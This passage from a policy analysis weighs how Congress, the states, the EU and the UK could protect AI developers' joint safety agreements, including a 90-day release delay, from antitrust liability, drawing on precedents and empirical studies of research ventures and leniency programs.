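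A drafter might therefore bar all damages and allow only injunctions that a government requests. S. 5105, the 2026 AI bill, does roughly this for exempt conduct, though it lets only the US Attorney General sue. One advantage is that a public enforcer can decline to challenge a delay that is preventing a disaster, whereas a lawyer whose fee depends on the recovery has little reason to hold back. The government can also handle classified evidence about a threat and keep dangerous test results away from lawyers for rival companies. And because an injunction applies only to the future, a judge can end an overlong delay without punishing the developers for their initial caution, so fear of damages would not push them to release a model early.

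The main drawback is for customers, who would get no compensation and would depend on an official who might be too busy or too friendly with the developers to act. This dependence is especially dangerous for a startup that loses access to cloud computing because it has not passed the tests in agreement B, since it might go out of business before any agency opened an investigation.

Congress could let private parties seek an injunction only when the government does not act. The Clean Air Act has a similar procedure. A citizen must usually notify the authorities 60 days before suing a polluter, and cannot sue if the authorities are already diligently pursuing the violation in court. Sixty days would use up most of a 90-day delay, so an AI statute would need a much shorter period, perhaps ten days. The startup could then reach a judge quickly, and the government could still control the case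 by suing first.

State attorneys general and private parties both seek federal antitrust injunctions under section 16 of the Clayton Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *California v. American Stores* (1990). A bill meant to end only private injunctions would therefore end the states' federal injunctions too if it simply made section 16 unavailable.

### State antitrust law

An exemption that covers only "the antitrust laws" leaves out state statutes, so a developer could still be sued under California law. In the leading case, *California v. ARC America* (1989), four states that had bought cement indirectly, mostly through contractors, claimed a share of a price-fixing settlement fund of more than $32 million. The Supreme Court let them rely on their own statutes because states have long regulated monopolies and unfair business practices, and because its limit on claims by indirect purchasers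 interpreted the federal statute without setting a policy for the states.

*ARC America* does not settle whether states can enforce their own antitrust laws against conduct that Congress has exempted. Developers would argue that a state cannot punish what Congress chose to allow. That argument has worked in fields that need one national rule. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), the Supreme Court agreed that baseball's federal exemption also defeated a player's claims under state antitrust law, and in *Connell Construction v. Plumbers* (1975) it held that federal labour law displaced state antitrust claims against a union. Shipping lines won a similar ruling from an appeals court. AI developers could argue that they need one national rule too, because a model's release date applies nationwide. But judges usually presume that Congress leaves state law alone unless it makes a different purpose clear,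 so a developer would be taking a considerable risk by relying on an exemption that does not mention state law.

Congress can avoid the dispute by choosing one of the explicit options below.

| What the federal statute does | State claims that remain | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Probably all, unless a court finds a conflict with federal law | Shipping Act of 1984 | Years of litigation over whether state law survives |
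| Preempts state law | Only those outside the clause's wording | Residency match | Removes the states' own remedies |
| Limits damages under similar state law | All, for the actual loss only | 1984 research act | Developers may pay twice for one loss |
| Lets states opt out | All, in states that opt out | Charitable annuities act | A few large states can undo most of the protection |

A preemption clause is the most certain of these, but its coverage depends on its wording. The word "similar" leaves doubt about whether the clause covers state laws that go further than federal law, and states keep adding such laws. According to The Legal 500, California has enacted its own ban on unlawful monopolization, which provides a separate basis for enforcement from 2027. A clause that displaced any state law "to the extent that it imposes liability for the conduct's effect on competition" would remove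 the doubt without listing statutes. It would also cover consumer protection claims like Florida's against ISS, as far as they concern competition.

A wider clause could displace useful state laws. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 displaces state laws "relating to" airlines' prices, routes and services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Act prevented state attorneys general from using general consumer protection law against misleading fare advertisements. If an AI statute displaced all state law relating to safety agreements, a developer that lied to customers about its test results might escape a state fraud suit. The clause might also displace state laws that require developers to report safety incidents.

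Limiting damages leaves state enforcers in place, but single damages under federal and state law can add up to more than the loss. Suppose agreement C keeps the price of older models high, and software vendors pay an extra $50 million and pass all of it on to their customers. The vendors can still recover the full $50 million under federal law, because *Hanover Shoe v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968) normally bars defendants from reducing an award by showing that the buyer passed the cost on. The vendors' customers can claim the same $50 million in states that allow indirect purchasers to sue. The developers would owe $100 million for a $50 million overcharge, or $300 million if both awards were trebled. Some state courts adjust for such overlaps, but a federal statute could require every court to do so.

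Letting states opt out respects their choices and works well when a state's decision affects mainly its own residents. Congress let states opt out of interstate bank branching in 1994, and only Texas and Montana did. A bank could decline to open branches there. A developer cannot easily delay a model in 48 states and release it in the other two, because people can use it from anywhere and the danger crosses state borders. If California alone opted out, the protection would not cover about 12 percent of the population. If losses followed population, $36 million of a $300 million loss would remain open to suit under California law, or $108 million after trebling. The developers would then probably plan the whole agreement around California law.

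### Whether to leave attorneys general free

State attorneys general are the natural check when the federal government does not act, and recent cases show that they will use their powers. The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, in early 2026. A group of states continued the case, and in April a federal jury found that the company had broken the law, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The Department also declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Twelve attorneys general sued, and in September they settled for commitments on film releases and spending, The Legal 500 reported. Critics complained that the settlement did not require the company to sell anything, so the states may have achieved less there than in the Live Nation case.

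Neither case involved an agreement between competitors, and an attorney general would find an AI safety agreement much harder to judge. Still, the cases help answer the worry that an administration might let favoured companies use safety as an excuse. If Congress bars private suits, the states may be the only enforcers left outside the federal government. The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* notes that state and federal enforcers have continued to split under different administrations.

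The case against leaving states free to sue is that one agreement could face fifty different judgments. Few attorneys general have staff who can assess whether a model might help someone build a weapon, and most have no access to classified information. An attorney general may also have political reasons to sue. The Florida suit shows that a dispute about values can become an antitrust case, and one state might attack an AI safety test as censorship while another attacked the same test as too weak. If any state won an injunction, the delay would probably end everywhere, because the other developers would not keep waiting. The developers might also have to defend suits in several courts, because since 2022 federal law has let state attorneys general keep their federal antitrust suits out of the process that combines related cases before one judge.

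When the Department announced in October 2026 that it had referred some local mergers to the states, Woodward said it would focus on deals with regional or national implications, the National Law Review reported. A pacing agreement would clearly have national implications, so federal enforcers would lead if the same approach applied. But the announcement doesn't prevent a state from suing when federal enforcers choose not to.

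Congress could allow state suits and coordinate them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 does this for websites that collect data from children. An attorney general must normally notify the FTC before suing, the FTC may join the case, and no state may bring a new suit against a company while the FTC is suing it over the same violation. For safety agreements, Congress could also require all state suits to go to one federal court. States could still act when federal agencies did not, and developers would face one judge. This seems better than excluding the states or leaving their suits uncoordinated, although it would slow a state down when customers needed help quickly.

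State attorneys general change often. In November 2026, Democrats gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. Many Democratic candidates had promised to address data centres and digital surveillance, which suggests an interest in technology companies but gives little indication of how they would view joint delays. Party is a poor guide in any case, since a Republican office brought Florida's suit against ISS and attorneys general from both parties joined the states' case against Live Nation. If a developer gets informal assurances from the current attorneys general, those officials may leave office before the agreement ends, and the assurances would not bind their successors.

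### What no US statute reaches

Developers sell the same models in Europe, and US law cannot protect them there. EU competition law applies to agreements that companies carry out in the EU or that foreseeably have substantial effects there, wherever the companies signed them. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $5 billion, far more than the treble damages in the examples above. Customers can also sue in national courts for their actual losses.

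The EU prohibition covers more than signed agreements. According to *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, a senior Commission official said in March that the Commission can pursue pricing-algorithm cases without a formal agreement by showing a concerted practice or an exchange of information. The Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that even a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a concerted practice. Agreement A could therefore be riskier in Europe if the test results revealed when a model would come out.

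Article 101 exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and the agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Companies judge for themselves whether they qualify and must prove it if challenged. Agreement B has a reasonable chance of qualifying. Agreement C would struggle to show that 90 days was indispensable once the safeguards were ready, and if every leading developer joined, little competition might remain. The Commission can also declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it. This is the nearest European equivalent of a waiver, but the Commission appears never to have used it. If the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*,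 from September 2026, reflects the Commission's thinking, it is unlikely to use the power for the first time on a joint slowdown.

The United Kingdom has its own version of these rules, and in October 2023 its regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published guidance to encourage useful environmental agreements between competitors. Companies can discuss a plan with the CMA in advance, and it promises not to fine them if it raised no concerns or if they dealt with the ones it raised. For agreements on climate change, the guidance also lets companies count benefits to all UK consumers, not only to the customers who pay more. Similar guidance for AI would let developers count the benefits of safety to the general public, which American courts do not.

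The CMA's promise covers only its own enforcement. Courts do not have to follow the guidance, and a customer can still sue for damages in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, where class actions can include everyone affected who does not opt out. An American business review letter has similar limits, though British courts do not treble damages.

The British government has a stronger power. A minister can exclude an agreement from the prohibition on anticompetitive agreements for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", which also blocks private claims. Ministers used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. They could presumably do the same for a joint delay of a dangerous model, and such an order can take effect within days. Developers would have to persuade the British government separately, whatever protection Congress had given them.

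## Checking whether protection changes what firms do

Congress would protect developers in the hope that they cooperate more on safety without competing less on everything else. Economists and government auditors have studied how companies responded to some older protections, mainly the 1984 research act and the damages limit for cartel members who confess. These studies can help a drafter judge whether a protection made a difference and whether companies abused it, but not which level of protection would have worked best, because none of them compares levels.

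### Ventures that registered under the 1984 act

The notices that research ventures file under the 1984 act give a rough count of the cooperation it protects. According to *Research and Development*, a chapter of a US government survey of science and technology, 913 ventures registered from 1985 to 2003. About one in seven included an American university. Registrations peaked in 1995 and then mostly declined, to 22 in 2003.

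The number of registered ventures cannot show whether the act increased cooperation, because there was no register before it. Some of the ventures were probably not new when they registered. Seven registered in January 1985 and 22 in February, compared with about five a month over the next few years. *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001) treats these early registrations as companies reporting work they had already begun, and leaves those two months out of its analysis.

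Link and colleagues tried to explain why registrations fell after 1995. They modelled the number of new ventures registered each month from March 1985 to December 1998 and found that companies registered more when America's trade balance in advanced technology was worse. Companies seem to have turned to their domestic rivals for help when foreign competitors were winning. Using a statistical test that doesn't require choosing a date in advance, the economists estimated that this pattern changed in December 1991, nine months after the Commerce Department announced the first grants under its Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of risky research with companies. After that date, registrations responded roughly ten times as strongly to the trade balance.

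On this account, registrations fell because American companies recovered and the grants shrank. The US share of world high-technology markets rose from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998, while the program's budget fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998. The published version of the study, *An analysis of policy initiatives to promote strategic research partnerships* (2002), concludes that the grants also led companies to form additional ventures with their own money.

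The economists considered two other events that might have led more companies to register. Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 suggested that antitrust enforcement would become stricter, and in 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production. The test did not pick out either date. This suggests that grants did more than wider legal protection to encourage ventures, but the evidence is indirect. The data cover the number of ventures but not their size, and a company's decision to register is separate from its decision to cooperate. Still, Congress might encourage agreement A, the exchange of threat reports and test results, as much by paying for shared tests as by changing antitrust law.

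Companies may also have gone on cooperating after they stopped registering. A separate database, compiled from newspapers and trade journals, recorded 695 new technology alliances worldwide in 2003, more than in any earlier year. This count is not directly comparable with the number of registrations, because it includes foreign companies and more than half of its 2003 alliances were in biotechnology. But many American companies were probably cooperating without registering. They may have doubted that anyone would sue them, or thought that a limit on damages was not worth giving public notice.

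Antitrust law is also only one obstacle to cooperation. Adams and Link studied joint ventures that included rivals and received money from the Advanced Technology Program. They attribute the ventures' difficulties, such as slow commercialization and lost intellectual property, to the partners often being potential competitors. AI developers protected from lawsuits would still be competitors, with reason to hide their best work from each other.

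### Sharing under the 2015 cybersecurity act

The evidence on cyber threat reports is thinner, and the best sign that antitrust worries affected companies predates the act. According to Just Security, the Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that some companies hesitated to share threat information, especially with competitors, because advisers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies tried to reassure them with the policy statement, and Congress passed the act 20 months later.

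It is hard to count how much companies shared under the act, because those that exchange threat reports with each other do not have to notify anyone. Just Security's claim that the act greatly improved certainty is about how lawyers understood the law, and the article gives no figures for sharing before and after 2015. Even a large increase would be hard to attribute to the antitrust clause, because Congress passed it together with a broader protection from lawsuits, and companies might have shared more anyway as attacks became more common.

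The act's lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 offers a better test. If companies sent each other far fewer reports during the lapse and resumed afterwards, the act's protections probably mattered, although the test could not separate the effect of the antitrust clause from that of the rest of the act. The industry groups that run these exchanges may have the records to check.

### Single damages and the decision to confess

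The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has tested the effect of a damages limit more directly. Congress ordered a study of the 2004 leniency act, which cuts damages for the first cartel member to confess. GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011) compared leniency applications in the six fiscal years before the act passed with those in the six years after.

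| | 1998–2003 | 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for leniency | 78 | 81 |
| Successful applications | 54 | 56 |
| Successful reports of a cartel unknown to the Justice Department | 17 | 33 |

The last row leaves out companies that were already under investigation over another cartel.

Total applications barely changed, but nearly twice as many successful applicants reported cartels that the Department had not known about, which are the reports it values most. The damages limit may have contributed, but the same act also raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten and the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million, and other countries were starting leniency programs. GAO could not separate these causes. The size of the change also depends on the years compared. Total applications rose 4 percent when GAO compared six-year periods and 22 percent when it compared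 five-year periods.

GAO also interviewed 15 defence lawyers, who between them had represented 18 successful applicants. Four of the companies had applied after the act, and their lawyers all said that the damages limit had encouraged the company to confess but had mattered less than prison or fines. For nine of the 14 earlier applicants, the lawyers described the threat of treble damages and joint liability as slightly or moderately important, and for all 14 they ranked prison and corporate fines first. The sample is small and includes only companies whose applications became public. It leaves out companies that considered confessing and decided against it, which could best explain what had stopped them.

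The one clear effect of the damages limit seems to have been to attract companies that did not need leniency. Of the 25 applications in fiscal year 2005, 19 were later withdrawn or rejected, 17 of them for lack of a criminal violation. Officials thought companies had rushed to report borderline conduct, possibly to qualify for the limit. A damages limit for safety agreements could similarly lead developers to file notices for threat reports that carry almost no antitrust risk. That would do little harm, but the agency would need enough staff to notice the few filings that mattered.

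The comparison with safety agreements is imperfect because cartel members fear prison most, while developers that announce an agreement publicly have little reason to fear it. Limiting damages might therefore affect developers' decisions more than cartel members', but GAO's study cannot show whether it would.

### Research ventures as a cover for collusion

Two studies have used the register of ventures to look for collusion among companies that the 1984 act protects. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, examined market shares. If competitors use a venture only to cut costs, they can sell more, and their market share grows. If they use it only to collude, they sell less to raise the price, and companies outside the venture pick up some of the lost sales. A venture can do both, but if its members lose market share, the collusion has outweighed the savings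 and customers are worse off.

The test assumes that ventures mainly reduce costs instead of creating new products. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* supports this for the act's first decade, when most ventures worked on production processes.

Duso and colleagues matched 1,013 members of the 785 ventures registered from 1985 to 1999 to company accounts. They compared these members with about 9,600 other companies in the same industries, allowing for research spending and for the trend in each company's market share. On average, joining a venture made no significant difference to market share. But companies gained share if their ventures included no direct competitors and lost it if they included at least one. The published version, *Collusion through joint R&D* (2014), again links collusion to large networks of direct competitors.

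The size of these networks mattered more than the size of any single venture. In 1999, for example, the oil company Chevron met nine of its 31 competitors through its ventures, but no more than five in any one venture. Duso and colleagues estimate that a network becomes a problem when it connects a company to 18 percent or more of its direct competitors. A developer with 11 or fewer direct competitors would reach that threshold by joining an agreement with two of them. The threshold is an average across many industries, most of them far less concentrated than frontier AI, so a court should not treat it as a safe limit. But it suggests that an agency should look at all of a developer's agreements together.

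The test would not work for every safety agreement. It depends on outsiders gaining the sales that members give up, so it would miss collusion if every leading developer joined. It would also count an honest pause as collusion. Under agreement C, the joint 90-day delay, members would lose customers to outsiders whether they were trying to prevent a disaster or to save money.

Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, studied companies' decisions to join research ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 in three industries with a history of antitrust suits. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency program much more generous to companies that confess, and in 1994 it added protection for individuals who come forward on their own. Both changes made collusion riskier, because any member could now report the others and escape prosecution, but they did not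 affect the benefits of joint research. If companies joined ventures only for the research, the changes should have made no difference. Sovinsky found that companies became much less likely to join.

| Industry | Average fall in the probability of joining a venture | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | 41% | 21–90% |
| Telecommunications | 34% | 20–94% |
| Petroleum refining | 33% | 24–54% |

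These figures suggest that the chance to collude was part of the attraction for some companies, not that a third of the ventures were cartels. Sovinsky claims only that the results are consistent with this. One of her examples is a memory-chip cartel. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing prices and paid more than $700 million in fines, while Micron avoided criminal fines by seeking leniency. The companies had also taken part in research ventures, but that doesn't prove that the ventures helped them fix prices.

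Registrations may also have fallen because even honest companies decided that meeting competitors was too risky once a partner could win immunity by reporting a conversation. GAO's finding that companies later rushed to report borderline conduct makes this plausible. Federal research grants also shrank in the later 1990s, and Link and colleagues attribute the fall to that. Sovinsky's study has the advantage of following individual companies and allowing for their size, finances and research spending, but part of the effect she attributes to leniency may be due to the loss of grants.

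The leniency program also gives a rough idea of which protections companies notice. According to Sovinsky, about one company a year applied before the 1993 changes, and more than one a month afterwards. When Congress added the damages limit in 2004, applications hardly rose. Immunity from prosecution therefore seems to have changed companies' behaviour far more than single damages did, although other conditions differed between the two periods.

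Neither study shows that antitrust protection caused the collusion. Both rely on ventures registered under the same act, so neither can compare them with similar unprotected ventures. The act does not protect price fixing, and companies that meet regularly can collude without legal protection. The studies do support caution about repeated contact between direct competitors, which agreement A would require.

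Economists could do this research because notices under the 1984 act are public. Notices under S. 5105, the 2026 AI bill, are confidential, so outsiders could not repeat either study for safety agreements. Congress could change this by publishing each agreement's members and dates after a year or two, when the information would no longer help an attacker. It could also order a GAO review, as it did for the leniency act, and require developers to keep the necessary records from the start.

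### What AI developers say about antitrust

The AI companies' own statements are more recent but less reliable. Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified about distillation (training one model on another's answers) to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on June 4, 2026. The chairman introduced the Forum as a nonprofit that leading AI companies founded and the industry supports, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

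Antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, and according to Just Security, Meserole said they had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it. He added that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. His testimony is stronger evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty because he spoke under oath and described a particular discussion that had not taken place.

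This testimony still comes from an organization whose members would benefit from an exemption, and a bill to grant one appeared seven weeks later. It also doesn't show that antitrust law was the only obstacle. Just Security, which supports the bill, acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. To discuss countermeasures, a developer has to tell its competitors how customers got past its defences, and it might not want to do that even with full immunity.

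The companies were still sharing to some extent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information about Chinese distillation earlier in 2026, and the Forum has helped its members exchange other information. Antitrust worries seem to have mainly affected steps that needed a joint decision. Some of that caution probably went further than the law required, since discussing suspicious accounts is close to the exchanges the agencies approved in 2014.

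OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, however, said on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, that the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. He cited the airline industry as a precedent, NDTV Profit reported. If the talks had already begun, developers can at least start to cooperate without new protection. But Lehane did not say what the companies had discussed or whether they had agreed on anything, so his statement does not show that they would sign agreement B or C without a statute.

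OpenAI had its own reasons for saying this. Admitting that it needed a waiver would have raised the question of whether its existing talks were legal, and the subscribers sued later that week. Ferguson spoke against an exemption on the same day as Lehane's briefing. OpenAI had also taken a different position before. Just Security lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the developers that have suggested for years that antitrust concerns prevent cooperation on security.

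Both accounts may be true, because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Meserole was talking about joint action against distillation, which might involve blocking the same customers or holding back the same models, while Lehane was talking about safety discussions. The industry later requested an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that developers want protection more for binding themselves to act together than for talking to each other.

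Congress could test these claims before it grants any protection. It could ask each developer to list the exchanges and agreements its lawyers have refused since 2024, with dates and a short description of each. Developers might resist because legal advice is usually confidential, but they could describe a proposal without revealing what their lawyers said about it. If most of the refused proposals were exchanges of threat reports, new guidance or a narrow statute would probably be enough. If most were joint delays, Congress would know that developers wanted protection for the agreements that carry the greatest risk to customers.

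## Putting three safety agreements through every level of protection

Even if Congress learned which agreements developers' lawyers had refused, it would still have to choose a level of protection for each. No court has ruled on an AI safety agreement, so the table below contains predictions based on existing statutes and cases from other industries. The predictions assume that each protective statute names section 5 of the FTC Act and similar state law, covers all three agreements, and makes plaintiffs pay the defendants' legal fees only for frivolous suits.

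| Level of protection | Federal enforcers | State attorneys general | Private plaintiffs | Legal certainty for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Can prosecute, seek an injunction and claim treble damages for the government's losses | Can seek an injunction and treble damages, and can use state law | Can seek an injunction, treble damages and legal fees | Low for delays, because a court chooses the test years later |
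| Single damages with fee-shifting | Can prosecute and seek an injunction; recover less only if the statute covers the government's own claims | Can seek an injunction and actual losses | Can seek an injunction, actual losses and fees; owe the defence's fees if the suit is frivolous | Developers can estimate the bill but not whether they will lose |
| Guaranteed rule-of-reason review | Very unlikely to prosecute; must prove harm to competition in a civil suit | Must prove harm to competition, under state law too | Same remedies as under ordinary law, but a more expensive case | Developers know the test but not the result |
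| Conditional exemption | Lose if developers prove the conditions, though S. 5105, the 2026 AI bill, lets the Attorney General seek some injunctions | Lose if developers prove the conditions | Lose if developers prove the conditions, often after discovery | High if the condition is a filed document, low if it is a motive |
| Full immunity | Cannot sue, unless the statute gives an agency that power | Cannot sue | Cannot sue | High for the conduct that the statute describes |

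The middle rows protect against different risks. Guaranteed rule-of-reason review nearly removes the risk of prison for executives but leaves the company exposed to treble damages. A damages limit reduces the company's exposure but leaves executives at risk of prison. A developer's preference will depend on whether it is more worried about prosecution or class actions.

### Agreement A: threat reports and test results

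Agreement A is probably lawful already. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that developers have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But according to Just Security, getting a business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion often takes months, which is too long for a researcher who finds a flaw that hackers could exploit this week. The article quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers would not allow significant contact between ordinary employees at different companies.

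Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that anyone sues over agreement A, that a full defence costs $25 million, and that the plaintiffs then have a 1 in 50 chance of proving a $10 million loss. The expected cost of the defence is $500,000, while the expected treble award is only $12,000. Single damages would save the developers $8,000 on average. A clause that let a judge dismiss the suit at the start, after perhaps $1 million in legal fees, would save them nearly $500,000.

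Single damages therefore do almost nothing for agreement A, and a guarantee of rule-of-reason review mostly confirms the test a court would use anyway. A conditional exemption helps if the developer can meet the condition by producing what it sent. That works for a list of malicious addresses but less well for test results, which can reveal when a model will come out.

Full immunity gives the quickest answer, but if it covered everything developers discussed at a safety meeting, it would also protect an exchange of release dates. Immunity limited to listed kinds of information would be nearly as quick. Mondaq's commentary advises companies to limit sensitive exchanges and to keep making their own decisions, and a statute could require both. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make their safety claims checkable, argued that joint work under proper antitrust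 procedures can benefit customers and build trust between laboratories. It also warned against using that aim as a cover for practices that harm customers.

Protection for agreement A should not depend on a signed contract or on membership in an industry body. Just Security reports that the Frontier Model Forum includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but not SpaceXAI or any startup. The company that most needs a warning may be outside the group.

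### Agreement B: common tests and a promise to add safeguards

The outcome for agreement B depends on whether safety counts as a benefit. The developers can fairly argue for rule-of-reason review under ordinary law, because the promise to hold back a model supports joint work on tests. They would then have to explain why customers need the agreement. Clubic reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. Plaintiffs could make almost the same argument, though it is weak for tests that concern weapons.

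Single damages would reduce what the developers pay if they lose in court, but a judge could still strike down the promise about releases and leave them with tests that nobody has to act on. Guaranteeing rule-of-reason review would remove a modest risk that a court applies the per se rule, but it would not solve the main problem. Agreement B's position would change most if Congress added a clause that counts a reduction in listed risks as a benefit.

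One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey objected that the engineers' case arguably rules out such balancing, that the agencies lack the expertise for it, and that accepting one social goal would invite many others. The objection is strongest when agencies or judges make the exception themselves. If Congress wrote the exception into a statute with a closed list of risks, a court would have no reason to extend it to other goals.

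A conditional exemption also suits agreement B fairly well, because the developers can use engineering records to show why each delay lasted as long as it did. Full immunity would provide more certainty but leave outside developers with no remedy if the members wrote tests that only they could pass. Another contributor to the Chamber's survey recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

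Agreement B could also make models less safe if members treated the tests as a limit on their own safety work. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former deputy head of the Antitrust Division, warned that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could lead to accusations of quality-fixing, Clubic reported. In quality-fixing, competitors agree not to improve their products, much as the European car makers did with emissions. A statute should exclude any promise that stops a member from doing more than the tests require.

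### Agreement C: a joint 90-day delay

A damages limit helps agreement C only a little, because a judge can still stop the agreement. Suppose the agreement would produce four delays in two years, each costing customers $300 million, and a judge ends it after the first. Single damages cut the developers' bill for that delay from $900 million to $300 million, but the public loses any protection the other three delays would have given. The limit is more valuable for a one-time delay of one model, which would probably be over before a judge could rule.

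Guaranteed rule-of-reason review removes the greatest danger, that a court condemns the delay without studying it. Customers could still easily prove harm, since the agreement keeps a product off the market. The developers' main defence, safety, would not count. A clause that made it count would help only while the delay was useful.

The developers could strengthen their case by tying the 90 days to outside testing. According to Just Security, a recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models, and earlier reports suggested that officials had considered 90 days. A developer that gave the government 90 days on its own would lose ground to rivals that gave 30. If all members agreed to allow 90 days for government testing, the testing would be a reason for the 90 days, which agreement C lacks once the safeguards are ready.

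A conditional exemption like the one in S. 5105 would cover agreement C if a jury believed the developers, but the Attorney General could still argue that the delay increased the listed risks. The government could cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Just Security, that open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. A 90-day delay would use up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that lead. The developers could reply that the delay also holds back Chinese labs, which cannot distill an unreleased model. Both arguments are plausible, and which is stronger depends on how much the foreign labs rely on distillation.

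Only full immunity would protect agreement C from every American antitrust suit, and even then the developers would face other legal risks. Holland & Knight lists several, including trade secrets, export controls, state laws on frontier AI and directors' fiduciary duties. For example, a shareholder who thought the board had given up three months of sales for no good reason could sue the directors, even if no customer could sue the company.

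### Combining levels

Congress has combined levels of protection before. The 1984 research act guarantees rule-of-reason review, limits damages and includes a fee clause, all in consecutive sections of the U.S. Code (2022). These protections work together because they apply at different points in a case.

The most useful combination for a joint delay is probably a conditional exemption, with single damages as a fallback for developers that acted in good faith but failed to meet its terms. Suppose a delay cost customers $100 million and would be unlawful without the exemption. The developers think they have a 60 percent chance of meeting every condition, a 30 percent chance of failing one despite acting in good faith, and a 10 percent chance of a jury finding bad faith.

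| Outcome | Chance | Owed under S. 5105 | Owed with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers meet every condition | 60% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Good faith, but a condition fails | 30% | $300 million | $100 million |
| Bad faith | 10% | $300 million | $300 million |
| Expected cost | | $120 million | $60 million |

The fallback halves the expected cost without reducing what customers can claim from developers that acted dishonestly. The U.S. Senate bill would need little rewriting to include the fallback. The bill already requires a developer to prove both good faith and an exclusive purpose, so a jury could decide each one separately. A developer that proved only good faith would owe single damages.

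The fallback to single damages could tempt developers to stretch the exemption, since a delay may save them more than they would owe. Congress could reduce the temptation by ending the fallback when the Justice Department objects in writing to a delay. Customers could then claim three times any loss after that date. The Department would have to read the notices promptly, which S. 5105 does not require.

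The statute also needs a test of good faith that a judge can apply from records, or the parties will fight over motives again. It could presume good faith if the developers filed an accurate notice, stayed within its terms and did not discuss prices. It could also limit each developer's share to the losses of its own customers, so that one company's careless emails would not ruin the others.

Guaranteed rule-of-reason review is a second fallback. Under S. 5105, a court that rejects the exemption can apply the per se rule, even to a delay that the developers described to the government in advance. If Congress guaranteed rule-of-reason review for notified conduct, customers would have to prove harm to competition before collecting anything. The statute should also prevent plaintiffs from using a failed exemption as evidence of a violation.

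Some combinations of protections are redundant. A damages limit adds nothing where full immunity applies. A penalty for frivolous suits hardly helps a developer whose defence goes to a jury, because a suit that lasts that long is rarely frivolous.

A single statute can also give different conduct different levels of protection. It could grant immunity for sharing listed technical information, guarantee rule-of-reason review with a safety clause for common tests, and exempt joint delays only after an official approves them. The definitions would have to be precise, because developers would try to describe a delay as an exchange of information. Suppose three developers share test results and each then waits three months without any stated promise. Customers would claim that the developers had agreed to delay, and the immunity for sharing should not prevent them from trying to prove it.

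### A sudden drop from full protection to treble damages

S. 5105 makes covered conduct lawful (section 3(a)) and preserves every suit over anything else (section 3(d)(2)), but it has no section on remedies. This is the bill's most serious drafting error, and a fallback level of protection would fix it.

The Shipping Act's two rules for honest mistakes are a more generous fix. They protect shipping lines that reasonably thought they were exempt, and under the U.S. Code a line that loses its immunity keeps it for past conduct. If an AI statute copied both rules, developers could rely on an exemption until a court took it away. But customers would receive nothing for a delay that broke the terms, so the rules suit delays that an official has approved better than delays that only the developers have examined.

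Minor mistakes need a simpler remedy. A statute could let developers correct a defective notice within ten days of learning about the defect, provided they had not hidden anything.

### Silence on state law

A drafter can find this error in the definitions, where "antitrust laws" is defined by reference to the Clayton Act alone or by a list of only federal statutes.

The 1984 research act has better wording for limiting damages under state law. In the U.S. Code, its limit applies to state laws "providing damages for conduct similar to that forbidden by the antitrust laws", while the leniency program's limit, in *Limitation on recovery*, covers "any similar State law". The difference could matter to plaintiffs who sue under a general ban on unfair business practices, which may not be similar to the Sherman Act even when the conduct they complain about is similar to what the Act forbids. Both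 clauses concern only damages, so a drafter who wants to stop state injunctions and civil penalties has to name those as well.

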